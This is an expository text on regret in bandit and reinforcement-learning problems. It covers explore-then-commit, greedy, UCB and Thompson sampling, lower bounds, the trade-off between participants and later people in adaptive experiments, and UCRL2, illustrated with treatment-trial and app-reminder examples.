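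A planner can do better by ending the trial when the evidence is clear. Garivier and colleagues analyse this for two options with normally distributed outcomes of variance 1. When the gap is unknown, the best design of this kind has a regret of about $4\ln T/\Delta$ for large $T$, compared with about $2\ln T/\Delta$ for the best method that never has to commit. The regret is twice as large because the planner cannot switch options after the trial. This result assumes that the trial alternates evenly between the options. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that without some such restriction, a method that never stops exploring would count as explore-then-commit, and the difference would disappear.

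### Realised, expected, worst-case and Bayesian regret

A programme with 50 people on each treatment would either commit to B and have a regret of 5 successes, or commit to A and have a regret of 995. These are realised regrets. The expected regret, 160, is their average weighted by probability, so no actual programme would lose 160 successes.

Expected regret still depends on the true success rates. With 275 people on each treatment, it is about 36 if B succeeds for 60% and about 76 if B succeeds for 53%. If a planner regards these as the only possibilities, the worst-case regret is 76. If the planner also thinks they are equally likely, the Bayesian regret, which is the average weighted by the planner's probabilities, is 56. Worst-case regret can be too pessimistic if the bad cases hardly ever occur, and Bayesian regret is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it.

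All four use the options' true averages. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) also defines a stricter version, which compares the learner with the option that would have done best on the random outcomes that occurred. Under that definition, someone who used B from the start could still have regret, because A might by chance have done better for these particular people. The paper therefore uses the version based on averages when outcomes are random draws.

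### Always choosing the option that looks best

A greedy learner, which always uses whichever option has the higher average so far, can lock in an early mistake, as Foster and Rakhlin's two-option example showed. Unlike explore-then-commit, it keeps updating the averages, so further use will reveal that it has overrated an option, but it won't discover that it has underrated one because it stops using that option.

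If the learner first tries A on one person and B on another, there is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 probability that A succeeds and B fails. In that case, B's average stays at 0 and A's stays above 0, so the learner never returns to B. Expected regret is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per person, or 200 lost successes among 10,000 people and 20,000 among a million. Regret that grows in proportion to $T$ is called linear.

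*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) uses a case with two options whose success rates are 0.9 and 0.1. The greedy learner misses the better option with a probability of at least 0.01, and when it does, it gets about 8,000 fewer successes over 10,000 people. But 81% of the time it has no regret after the first tries, so most operators who tried this method would find nothing wrong with it.

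*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) shows that when the gap is small enough, the probability of failure falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of starting samples. A hundred times as much starting data may therefore make failure only ten times less likely.

Greedy learning does work in some problems, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly which ones for learners that know a finite list of possible reward patterns. The greedy learner can get stuck if the list contains a decoy, which is a false pattern where an inferior option has its true average reward but every other option is worse. Using that option never produces evidence against the decoy. If there is no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically. For example, a learner that knows the success rates of A and B sum to 1.1 can tell that B is better once it finds that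 A succeeds half the time. Varied contexts can have a similar effect, because different options look best for different people, so the learner gets data on all of them. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning succeeds in linear contextual bandits if the contexts are diverse enough, but fails on almost all instances of several common problems without contexts.

Jedor and colleagues defend the greedy method for problems with many options and relatively few rounds. If many options are nearly as good as the best, a greedy learner soon finds one of them, while methods that explore more are still trying out the options.

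Low regret over a short run can also hide a tendency to settle permanently on a worse option. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports on language models trained to play 300-round bandit problems. Training reduced their regret, but the trained models permanently abandoned the best option more often than the untrained model did.

### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound method (UCB) avoids getting stuck by giving options credit for being uncertain. The textbook's version, UCB1, works as follows:

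1. Try each option once.
2. For each option, compute the average result so far, $\bar\mu_a$, and a margin $r_a = \sqrt{2 \ln T / n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of people who have received it.
3. Give the next person the option with the highest $\bar\mu_a + r_a$, update the numbers and repeat from step 2.

An option can have a high sum because it has done well or because few people have received it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows how this differs from greedy choice. Options 1 and 2 have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes. Option 3 has had five tries and two successes. A greedy learner picks option 1. With $T$ = 10,000, UCB1 has margins of 0.14 for the first two options and 1.92 for the third. Adding these to the observed success rates gives sums of 0.74, 0.54 and 2.32, so UCB1 picks option 3. If option 3 kept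 succeeding 40% of the time, UCB1 would keep using it until about 163 people had received it. Option 2 has the same observed success rate but gets no further tries, because 1,000 results have already narrowed its margin.

The proof that UCB1 can't use a bad option too often is short. The margins are wide enough that, with a probability of at least $1 - 2/T^2$, every option's true average stays within its margin throughout. Suppose that holds and UCB1 nevertheless picks an inferior option $a$. Then

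$$\mu_a + 2r_a \;\ge\; \bar\mu_a + r_a \;\ge\; \bar\mu_{*} + r_{*} \;\ge\; \mu^*,$$

where the asterisks mark the best option. The middle step holds because UCB1 picked $a$, and the outer steps because the margins are correct. So $\Delta_a \le 2r_a$, and putting in the formula for $r_a$ gives $n_a \le 8 \ln T/\Delta_a^2$. By the gap decomposition, option $a$ therefore contributes at most about $8\ln T/\Delta_a$ to the regret.

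For A and B with 10,000 people, this guarantee allows up to about 7,400 uses of A, which is hardly reassuring. UCB1 should do much better. It ends up near the point where the two sums are equal, so ignoring chance fluctuations, about 880 people get A, for a regret of 88. That is still twice the regret of the trial with 200 people on each treatment. But with a million people, the same calculation gives UCB1 a regret of about 250, while the fixed trial has an average regret of about 2,190 because of its 2.2% chance of committing to A.

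### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling randomises instead of adding a margin. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials. For outcomes that are either successes or failures, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets it out in these steps:

1. For each option, keep a count of successes $S_a$ and failures $F_a$, both starting at zero.
2. For each option, draw a random success rate from the Beta distribution with parameters $S_a + 1$ and $F_a + 1$. This distribution describes which success rates are plausible given the counts, if all rates seemed equally likely at the start.
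3. Give the next person the option with the highest draw, update that option's counts and repeat from step 2.

The first patient is equally likely to get A or B. If that patient gets A and it fails, low success rates for A become more plausible, and the second patient has a two-in-three chance of getting B. In general, the probability of choosing an option equals the probability that it is the best one, given the data and the initial assumption.

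In the three-option example, Thompson sampling picks the options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It tests the uncertain third option on some people while most continue to get the first. An ε-greedy learner would divide its exploration equally among the options, wasting some of it on the second, which has almost no chance of being best.

Russo and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling and greedy choice 10,000 times each, over 1,000 rounds, on three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. By the end, Thompson sampling chose the best option in the vast majority of runs, and its average regret per round was approaching zero, while the greedy learner's was not. Every option started with an estimated success rate of 0.5, so two early successes with the worst option could be enough to keep the greedy learner on it.

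### How low regret can go

No learner can avoid regret altogether unless it already knows the answer. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit for learners that do reasonably well on every problem of a given kind. (A learner that always uses B has no regret when B is better, but it fails badly when A is, so the theorem excludes it.) For success-or-failure outcomes, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the result as

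$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a, \mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,(\ln p - \ln q) + (1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl, measures how much evidence each result provides, on average, that an option's success rate is $p$ and not $q$.

The logarithm arises because the learner must rule out that A's poor results were bad luck. After $n$ people have received A, there is a chance of roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}}$ that an option slightly better than B would have produced results as poor as A's. If A were that good, giving up on it would add regret proportional to $T$. To keep the expected regret from this mistake small, the learner must use A about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}$ times.

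For A and B, kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204. In the long run, each tenfold increase in the number of people therefore requires giving A to at least 113 more of them, which loses about 11 successes. Somebody will occasionally get the worse treatment however long the programme runs, but the chance that each newcomer gets it shrinks towards zero.

With 10,000 people, the formula gives a regret of 45, which is more than the 36 for the best fixed trial. There is no contradiction. The limit applies only as $T$ grows without end, and Garivier and colleagues note that algorithms in experiments often have lower regret than the formula gives. (The planner of that trial also had to know the gap.)

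Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that Thompson sampling matches the Lai–Robbins limit for success-or-failure outcomes, which settled a question open since 1933. KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB with tighter margins, also matches the limit.

The Lai–Robbins limit holds the success rates fixed while the number of people grows. A second limit fixes the number of people and considers the hardest success rates for that number. For any learner with $K$ options and $T$ people, some set of success rates makes its expected regret at least a constant times $\sqrt{KT}$.

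Expected regret is highest when the gap between the treatments is intermediate. Suppose A has a 50% success rate, 10,000 people are treated, and the trial has a fixed length that is the best one for each gap. If B is better by 30 percentage points, a short trial is enough and expected regret is about 16. It is 36 at a gap of 10 points and about 52 at 3 points. At 0.2 points, the trial gives little indication of which treatment is better, but choosing the worse one does so little harm that expected regret is only about 9.

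The $\sqrt{KT}$ rate means that the worst-case loss per person is proportional to $\sqrt{K/T}$. With two treatments and 10,000 people, that is roughly one percentage point. Quadrupling the number of people doubles the worst-case total but halves the loss per person, whereas quadrupling the number of treatments doubles both. UCB1 comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of this rate, as does Thompson sampling, according to *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a modified UCB method that matches the rate up to a constant factor.

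### Rare but very large losses

Methods that do best on expected regret have a higher risk of very large regret than their averages suggest. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study learners that exactly match the Lai–Robbins limit. They prove that, for most kinds of continuous outcome, the probability of a regret greater than $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, so a regret ten times as large is only about ten times less likely.

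The most likely cause is that the best option does badly in its first few uses. Suppose B fails for the first ten people who receive it, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. KL-UCB will then leave B alone until about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, people have been through the programme. Each further failure at the start is 2.5 times less likely but doubles the wait. (This makes the tail somewhat thinner than $1/x$, as is typical of success-or-failure outcomes.)

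Fan and Glynn find that more exploration makes a large regret less likely but raises expected regret. If a UCB method explores $1+b$ times as much, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. They also show that if outcomes for the best option vary more than the designer assumed, regret can grow almost in proportion to $T$, much faster than the theory predicts.

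Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to much broader classes of outcomes. They mention clinical trials as a setting where unusually large regret could expose many patients to an inferior treatment. For a single trial, it seems sensible to accept a somewhat higher expected regret in return for a thinner tail, because there may be no later trials to offset a very bad result.

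### What sublinear regret does not promise

Researchers usually count a learner as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that $R_T/T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows. By the identity at the start of this section, effective utility then approaches the utility of the best policy, but sublinearity doesn't determine how long that takes. The fixed trial with 200 people on each treatment was better than UCB1 for 10,000 people, even though UCB1 has sublinear regret and the trial doesn't. In an extreme case from Jedor and colleagues, a problem with a continuous range of options, the proven upper bound on greedy regret is lower than that of a specialised method until $T$ reaches about $10^{46}$. These bounds are guarantees, not measured losses, but no programme will ever treat enough people for the specialised method's guarantee to become the better one.

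Sublinear regret also implies that later people lose less on average than earlier ones. In the trial with 200 people on each treatment, the first 400 people lose an average of 0.05 successes, and everyone after them loses an average of about 0.002. Total regret doesn't show this difference, because it is the same whether the loss is spread evenly or falls on a few hundred people at the start.

Finally, a learner can have low regret simply because it is compared with a weak policy. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient. Treatment A cures 80% of the first type and 40% of the second, and treatment B does the reverse. Either treatment given to everyone cures 60%. A system that ignores the patient's type therefore has no regret compared with the best single treatment, even though a policy that matched treatment to type would cure 80%.

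A weaker comparison can make sense when there are so many options that finding the very best may be unrealistic. The textbook describes a version of regret for this case, which leaves out a small top fraction of the options. But a weaker comparison can also hide the losses that matter most. A lender that refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, for example, may have no regret compared with the best policy that also refuses them.

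## Why the best design for participants differs from the best design for later people

Most learning periods end. A trial closes or a company settles on one version of its product, and everyone who comes afterwards gets whatever the learning produced. Cumulative regret counts what participants lost along the way, but later people are affected only by how good the final choice is. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, measure this with simple regret,

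$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n},$$

where $J_n$ is the option that the learner recommends after $n$ people. It is the average utility that each later person loses because the recommendation may not be the best option.

Which regret matters more depends on who the participants are. Bubeck and colleagues point out that cumulative regret is important in a trial for a severe disease because the participants are patients who need a cure. A cosmetics company testing several formulas of a cream mainly wants to sell the right one, and it loses little if some volunteers get a poor one.

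### Weighting the two regrets by the number of people

In the explore-then-commit example, treatment A succeeds for 50% of people and B for 60%, and a trial determines which one the rest of the first 10,000 people get. Suppose another million people then get the treatment the trial picked. Expected simple regret is the 0.1 gap times the chance that the trial picks A.

| People on each treatment in the trial | Expected regret, first 10,000 | Expected simple regret | Expected loss, next million | Total |
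|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 160 | 0.016 | 15,600 | 15,800 |
| 200 | 41 | 0.002 | 2,170 | 2,210 |
| 500 | 51 | 0.00007 | 70 | 120 |

Counting only the first 10,000 people, the trial with 200 people on each treatment is the best of the three. Once the next million are counted too, it loses about 18 times as many successes as the trial with 500.

If everyone counts equally, the planner should minimise

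$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] + T'\,\mathbb{E}[r_T],$$

where $T$ is the number of people during learning and $T'$ the number afterwards. Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024), in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*, use this sum as their objective. Here the larger trial becomes the better choice once about 4,700 people follow the first 10,000. With a million to follow, the best fixed trial puts about 690 people on each treatment, compared with 275 when nobody follows. So a hundred times as many people justify a trial only two and a half times as long.

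The same sum applies to the 1,000-patient example, where shifting patients towards B gained 30 successes over an equal split. With 200 patients on A and 800 on B, the chance of ending up with A is about 0.55%, compared with 0.07% under the equal split. Each later patient therefore loses about 0.0005 more successes on average, and the shifting design is better overall unless more than about 60,000 patients follow. (This treats the 200/800 split as fixed in advance. A design that shifts in response to results can starve B after a bad start, which makes the wrong choice more likely.)

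### Why low regret limits what a learner can know

Low cumulative regret guarantees fairly low simple regret. If a learner recommends each option with a probability equal to the share of participants who received it, expected simple regret is $\mathbb{E}[R_n]/n$, the average loss per participant. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that low cumulative regret also prevents simple regret from falling as fast as it otherwise could.

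Suppose a learner guarantees that its expected regret is at most a constant times $\varepsilon(n)$ on every problem with success-or-failure outcomes. Take any three or more options with different success rates, all below 1. Then for some ordering of the options,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two options and $D$ is a constant that depends on the success rates. The condition about ordering is there because a learner that always picks the first option on the list has no regret when that option happens to be the best.

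The proof considers the case where the best option fails every time the learner tries it. The learner then can't rule out that the option is worthless, and to keep regret low it has to give up on worthless options quickly, after roughly $\varepsilon(n)$ tries. In the earlier KL-UCB example, ten early failures, which had about a one in 10,000 chance of happening, made the learner set B aside for a long time. With an equal split, the learner would keep trying the option, which would almost certainly succeed at some point.

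For the best bandit algorithms, $\varepsilon(n)$ is $\ln n$, so the lower bound is a power of $n$. Doubling the number of participants then divides the bound by a fixed number. Under an equal split, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks exponentially, so doubling the number of participants roughly squares it, for example from 1% to 0.01%. To get this exponential rate, a learner has to give every option a fixed share of participants, and regret then grows in proportion to $n$.

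The theorem applies to long experiments and does not specify the constant $D$. Bubeck and colleagues also show, through theory and simulation, that methods designed for low cumulative regret can make better final choices than an equal split when $n$ is small or moderate. With few participants, an equal split assigns too many of them to clearly bad options.

### Exploration sampling

Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, modify Thompson sampling for a government or charity that will adopt one of several programmes. Participants arrive in waves. Let $p_d$ be the probability, given the results so far, that option $d$ is the best. Thompson sampling gives option $d$ to a share $p_d$ of the next wave, whereas exploration sampling gives it to a share

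$$q_d = \frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{\sum_{d'} p_{d'}(1-p_{d'})}.$$

If three options have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% of being best, exploration sampling assigns them 48%, 38% and 14% of the wave. No option gets more than half. With only two options, $p_d(1-p_d)$ is the same for both, so the method always splits participants equally. It protects participants from bad treatments only by assigning fewer of them to options that have become unlikely to be best.

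Kasy and Sautmann simulated the methods with success rates and sample sizes from three published field experiments. The table shows results for ten waves, averaged over 100,000 runs. Each cell gives the number of successes lost per 100 participants, followed by the number lost per 100 later people.

| Experiment that supplied the success rates | Equal split | Thompson sampling | Exploration sampling |
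|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro | 17.8 / 0.51 | 4.2 / 0.13 | 7.0 / 0.08 |
| Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak | 12.0 / 0.54 | 2.1 / 0.43 | 2.5 / 0.39 |
| Cohen, Dupas and Schaner | 7.4 / 0.85 | 2.8 / 0.61 | 3.1 / 0.60 |

Both adaptive methods beat the equal split for participants and later people alike, because dropping clearly inferior options spares participants from them and leaves more participants for comparing the better ones. The two goals conflict over the remaining options. Giving most participants the current leader is best for them, but it leaves less data on the leader's rivals, which would benefit later people. In the first experiment, Thompson sampling produced about 29 more successes among roughly 1,000 participants than exploration sampling did. Exploration sampling's better final choice would make up for that only after about 57,000 later people had received it.

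Kasy and Sautmann had claimed that the method's expected simple regret falls at the best possible exponential rate for a design that gives the best option half the participants. A comment, *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021), gave a counterexample, and they withdrew the claim in Kasy and Sautmann (2021), *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"*. Their proof had shown that assignment shares settle down with a probability approaching one, but the rare runs in which they don't can dominate expected regret. The corrected theorem shows that the probability, given the data, that the best option is inferior shrinks as fast as it can when half the participants receive that option. The counterexample needs more than $10^{347}$ treatments, although Kasy and Sautmann presume that smaller counterexamples exist. The simulation results don't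 depend on the theorem.

They also tried exploration sampling in the field with Precision Agriculture for Development, an organisation that advises farmers by phone. It wanted to find the best way to enrol rice farmers in one Indian state, and counted a call as a success if the farmer answered five questions. There were six options: a morning or evening call, each with no text message, a text an hour ahead, or a text a day ahead. Over 17 waves and 10,000 phone numbers, the best-performing option, a 10 am call with a text an hour ahead, was used for 3,931 farmers and succeeded 19.3% of the time. The worst was used for 366. The overall success rate was 18.04%, against an estimated 17.15% for an equal split, or about 90 more completed calls. At the end there was still a one-in-four chance that another option was better. Since nobody ran an equal split alongside, the trial can't show whether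 exploration sampling led to a better final choice.

### Trading the length of an experiment against regret

In *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2024) study a planner who can stop an experiment at any time and wants to stop early, for instance because adaptive experiments are expensive to run. They compare the experiment's expected length with total regret, which here includes the losses of people treated after it ends.

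The main method is top-two Thompson sampling. For each person, it runs Thompson sampling repeatedly until two different options have come up, a leader and a challenger, then assigns the leader with probability $\beta$ and the challenger otherwise. Ordinary Thompson sampling is the case $\beta = 1$. Exploration sampling behaves like $\beta = 1/2$ in large populations.

For any $\beta$ of at least 1/3, Qin and Russo prove that some design keeps the experiment's length to at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the minimum and its total regret to at most $1/\beta$ times the minimum. With $\beta = 1/2$, the experiment is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one and has at most twice the lowest possible regret. Top-two Thompson sampling with a fair coin achieves this. With $\beta = 0.9$, regret is within about 11% of the minimum, and the experiment is at most ten times as long as the shortest.

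With two treatments and normally distributed outcomes, the experiment's length is in theory proportional to $1/(\beta(1-\beta))$ and its regret to $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of participants given the better treatment. An equal split is the quickest design, but its regret is twice the minimum, the same factor that Garivier and colleagues found for explore-then-commit. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the experiment 2.8 times as long but reduces regret by 44%.

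All of these designs protect later people well. The stopping rule keeps the chance of choosing a wrong option below $1/n$ for a population of $n$, so the average combined loss to later people is less than one person could lose from a wrong option. Nearly all the regret therefore falls on participants. These results hold only when the population is very large compared with the experiment. Qin and Russo warn against relying on these results if the population is small, experimentation is costly or the options are almost indistinguishable, since it may then be better to adopt an inferior option quickly than to keep experimenting to be sure of the best one.

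### The charitable-giving experiment

When the final policy can treat different people differently, the learner has to compare options within many kinds of people and is more likely to drop an option too early. *Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) proves that a contextual bandit can't have the best worst-case guarantee on cumulative regret and also take full advantage of easy problems to reduce simple regret. On favourable problems, raising the algorithm's setting $\omega$ from 1 to 4 can halve the guaranteed simple regret but doubles the guaranteed cumulative regret. Without contexts, splitting people equally among the remaining options and dropping each one once it is clearly worse improves both guarantees on easy problems.

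Athey and colleagues measured the conflict in the experiment that used survey answers to choose which charity to show each person. Participants answered questions about their background, politics and media use, then saw one charity's logo and description. They rated how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation to it, on a scale from −10 to 10. The eight charities in the main experiment included Greenpeace, Planned Parenthood, Black Lives Matter and the National Rifle Association. Athey and colleagues removed the Salvation Army after a pilot because both liberals and conservatives liked it, and they wanted targeting to be worthwhile.

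Before the main experiment, they used data from 3,064 pilot participants to build simulated populations and compared five ways of assigning charities:

- uniform assignment, which gives every charity the same chance
- Thompson sampling with a linear model of how ratings depend on a person's answers
- exploration sampling with the same kind of model
- top-two Thompson sampling with the same kind of model
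- TreeBagging, their own method

TreeBagging draws 50 random resamples of the data so far and fits a small decision tree to each. A person's chance of being shown a charity is the share of trees that would select it. Two changes protect the final policy. First, each charity keeps a minimum probability that declines very slowly. By the published formula, this minimum is still about 8% after 1,500 people. Uniform assignment would give each charity 12.5%, so nearly two-thirds of assignments are still spread evenly. Second, the final rule can use only the four charities that the trees selected most.

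The table shows the simulations in which tastes varied most, averaged over more than 1,000 runs, on the rating scale.

| Method | Value of final policy | Regret per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform assignment | 6.03 | 5.55 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 5.99 | 4.18 |
| Exploration sampling | 6.03 | 4.33 |
| Top-two Thompson sampling | 6.01 | 4.32 |
| TreeBagging | 6.10 | 4.44 |

The three standard methods reduced participants' regret by 22–25%, but in all four sets of pilot simulations they produced a worse final policy than uniform assignment did, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to about 0.6%. Two of these methods, exploration sampling and top-two Thompson sampling, were designed for choosing a final policy. Athey and colleagues suspect that the algorithms dropped charities too quickly. TreeBagging improved the final policy by about 1% over uniform assignment and cut participants'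 regret by about 20%.

Which design is better overall depends on how many people follow the learning phase. With 1,500 people in that phase, Thompson sampling gives participants about 2,060 more rating points in total than uniform assignment, but its final policy gives each later person 0.037 points less. Thompson sampling is therefore better overall if fewer than about 56,000 people follow. Compared with TreeBagging, it is better only if fewer than about 3,800 follow.

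In December 2021 Athey and colleagues ran TreeBagging on new participants, collecting 1,560 valid responses in ten batches. They then evaluated the resulting policies on a separate group. Showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single choice, scored 4.69, and the targeted rule scored 5.65. The whole gain came from people the rule assigned the NRA. In the groups assigned Black Lives Matter and Planned Parenthood, Greenpeace had the higher estimated score, although the difference for Black Lives Matter could be due to chance.

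During the learning phase, participants gave an average rating of 3.37. The estimate for uniform assignment was 1.91, with a standard error of 0.83, so the benefit is somewhat uncertain from the live data alone. Athey and colleagues didn't run the three standard bandit methods on real participants. When they repeated the simulations with data from the main experiment, TreeBagging again gained about 1% on the final policy and about 20% on regret. The standard methods sometimes beat uniform assignment on the final policy too, so their deficit on the pilot data is weaker evidence of a general problem than the pilot comparison suggests.

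### Re-employment bonuses in Pennsylvania

*AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated experiments based on real data, provides a second measurement. One of its sources is the Pennsylvania Reemployment Bonus Demonstration, which tested six bonus programmes meant to reduce the time people spent on unemployment insurance. Each person in the records experienced only one programme, so Wang and colleagues used a linear model to estimate what would have happened under the others.

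A simulation with five batches of 10,000 people varied $\beta$ in top-two Thompson sampling from 0.2 to 1. Higher values reduced participants' regret but led to a worse final policy. Ordinary Thompson sampling ($\beta = 1$) was best for participants, and values near 0.2 were best for later people. This pattern matches theory, but it may depend on how often the learner can adapt. In a separate comparison with ten batches of 5,000, ordinary Thompson sampling led to a slightly better final policy than the top-two version.

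Adapting can also hurt later people when conditions change during the experiment. Wang and colleagues built 241 simulated settings from online tests at the fashion retailer ASOS, where the version with the best results changed from day to day. The goal was to find the best version on average over ten periods. When assignments could be updated only between large batches of users, every adaptive method they tested did worse at this than uniform assignment, because a version that did well on one day got too many of the next day's users. Thompson sampling did much better than uniform assignment when it accounted for the date and could update after every user.

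### When later people need something different

So far, we have assumed that later people want the same outcome as participants and can receive the same kinds of policy. Xu and colleagues argue that the task often changes between the two groups. The designers of a health app might first try to maximise healthy behaviour, then change the goal when they notice that too few users respond. Or the first version might have to treat everyone alike, while the next can use information about each person.

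Suppose there are two equally common types of person. Treatment 1 helps 60% of the first type and 40% of the second. Treatment 2 helps 40% of the first type and 50% of the second. A learner that must treat everyone alike should choose treatment 1, which helps 50% on average against 45%, so it stops using treatment 2. If the next policy can distinguish the types, the second type should get treatment 2, but the learner has collected hardly any data on whether treatment 2 helps 50% of them or only 30%.

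If the task stays the same, such ignorance does limited harm. An option that is hard to distinguish from the best is also nearly as good, so a mistake costs later people little. In worst-case terms, cumulative regret can then grow like $\sqrt{T}$ while simple regret falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and both rates are the best possible. (The bound of Bubeck and colleagues instead holds the success rates fixed as the experiment grows.) Once the goal or the allowed policies change, an option that was inferior for participants can be much the best for later people. Xu and colleagues construct problems for which every learner satisfies

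$$\mathbb{E}[r]\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[R_T]} \;\ge\; \text{constant}.$$

If cumulative regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, simple regret cannot fall faster than $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, simple regret after 10,000 participants is then at least 0.1, compared with 0.01 if the learner had explored throughout.

They then work out how much to explore when $T'$ people follow. If $T$ is below about $T'^{2/3}$, the learner should assign everyone at random. Between $T'^{2/3}$ and $T'^{4/3}$, it should assign a share of about $T'^{2/3}/T$ at random and use an ordinary low-regret method for the rest. Above $T'^{4/3}$, it needs no extra exploration. For a million later people, the two boundaries are 10,000 and 100 million, so the learner would randomly assign about 10% of 100,000 participants, or all of 10,000. These are worst-case orders of magnitude, so they don't give exact trial sizes. By contrast,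 about 1,400 of the 10,000 were enough in the earlier example, where the task stayed the same and the gap was ten percentage points.

Xu and colleagues simulated both kinds of change with an upper-confidence-bound learner. Its average regret in the first task fell towards zero, but its simple regret in the second task stayed constant however long it ran. When they made 10% of its choices random, simple regret in the second task went to zero, but participants in the first task kept losing a constant amount on average.

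## Decisions with lasting effects and limits on exploration

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, one mistake can keep causing losses because it changes the situations the system faces later.

Suppose a health app decides each day whether to remind a user to walk. A responsive user takes a walk with probability 0.5 after a reminder and 0.3 without one, but each reminder has a 20% chance of annoying the user. An annoyed user walks with probability 0.1 whatever the app does, and has a 5% chance of becoming responsive again on each day without a reminder. Reminding a responsive user makes a walk that day more likely but can reduce walking over time. If the app sends reminders on every responsive day and none while the user is annoyed, the user spends about 5 days walking at the 0.5 rate and then about 20 days at the 0.1 rate. This averages 0.18 walks per day, compared with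 0.3 if the app never sends reminders.

### Regret over episodes and over one unbroken run

When decisions have lasting effects, regret has to compare whole sequences of events. It has two standard definitions, depending on whether the system is ever reset.

If it does, each stretch between fresh starts is an episode, such as one patient's course of treatment. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected total reward in an episode under policy $\pi$. If the learner uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

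$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_k)\big).$$

Decisions affect each other within an episode but not across episodes, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in an episode of $H$ steps is at most $H$. The learner starts afresh with each episode, but this does not undo harm to people treated in earlier ones. If a treatment permanently injures the fortieth patient, that patient stays injured even though the next one arrives uninjured.

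For a single run without fresh starts, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as

$$R_T = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\rho^*$ is the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain in the long run. In the app example $\rho^*$ is 0.3, so sending a reminder on every responsive day has a regret of about 0.12 walks per day.

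### UCRL2 and the diameter

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, extends the idea behind upper confidence bounds from single options to whole models of the environment. It works as follows:

1. From the data so far, estimate the average reward of each action in each state and the probabilities of moving to other states.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which gives a set of plausible environments.
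3. Find the plausible environment that allows the highest average reward, and a policy that is nearly the best one for it.
4. Follow that policy until the number of uses of some action in some state has doubled, then repeat from step 1.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \ln(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The new quantity here is the diameter, $D$. For any two states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest, and note how many steps it needs on average. The diameter is the largest of these numbers over all pairs of states:

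$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

In the app example, daily reminders turn a responsive user into an annoyed one in 5 days on average, and recovery takes 20 days, so the diameter $D$ is 20. The bound depends on $D$ because an exploring learner can end up in a bad part of the environment and need up to $D$ steps on average to get out.

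The bound shows that average regret per step goes to zero, but it is very loose. For the app, with two states and two actions, the bound on average loss falls below 1 per day, the most any app can lose, only after about 78 million days (taking $\delta$ = 0.05). Actual losses may be far smaller. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any learner there is an environment in which expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$ are large enough. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, this minimum is about 670. A later method has an upper bound that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, so a longer recovery time does increase the loss from learning.

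Now suppose that an annoyed user sometimes deletes the app. No policy leads back from that state, so the diameter is infinite. The UCRL2 bound is then infinite too, so it places no limit on regret.

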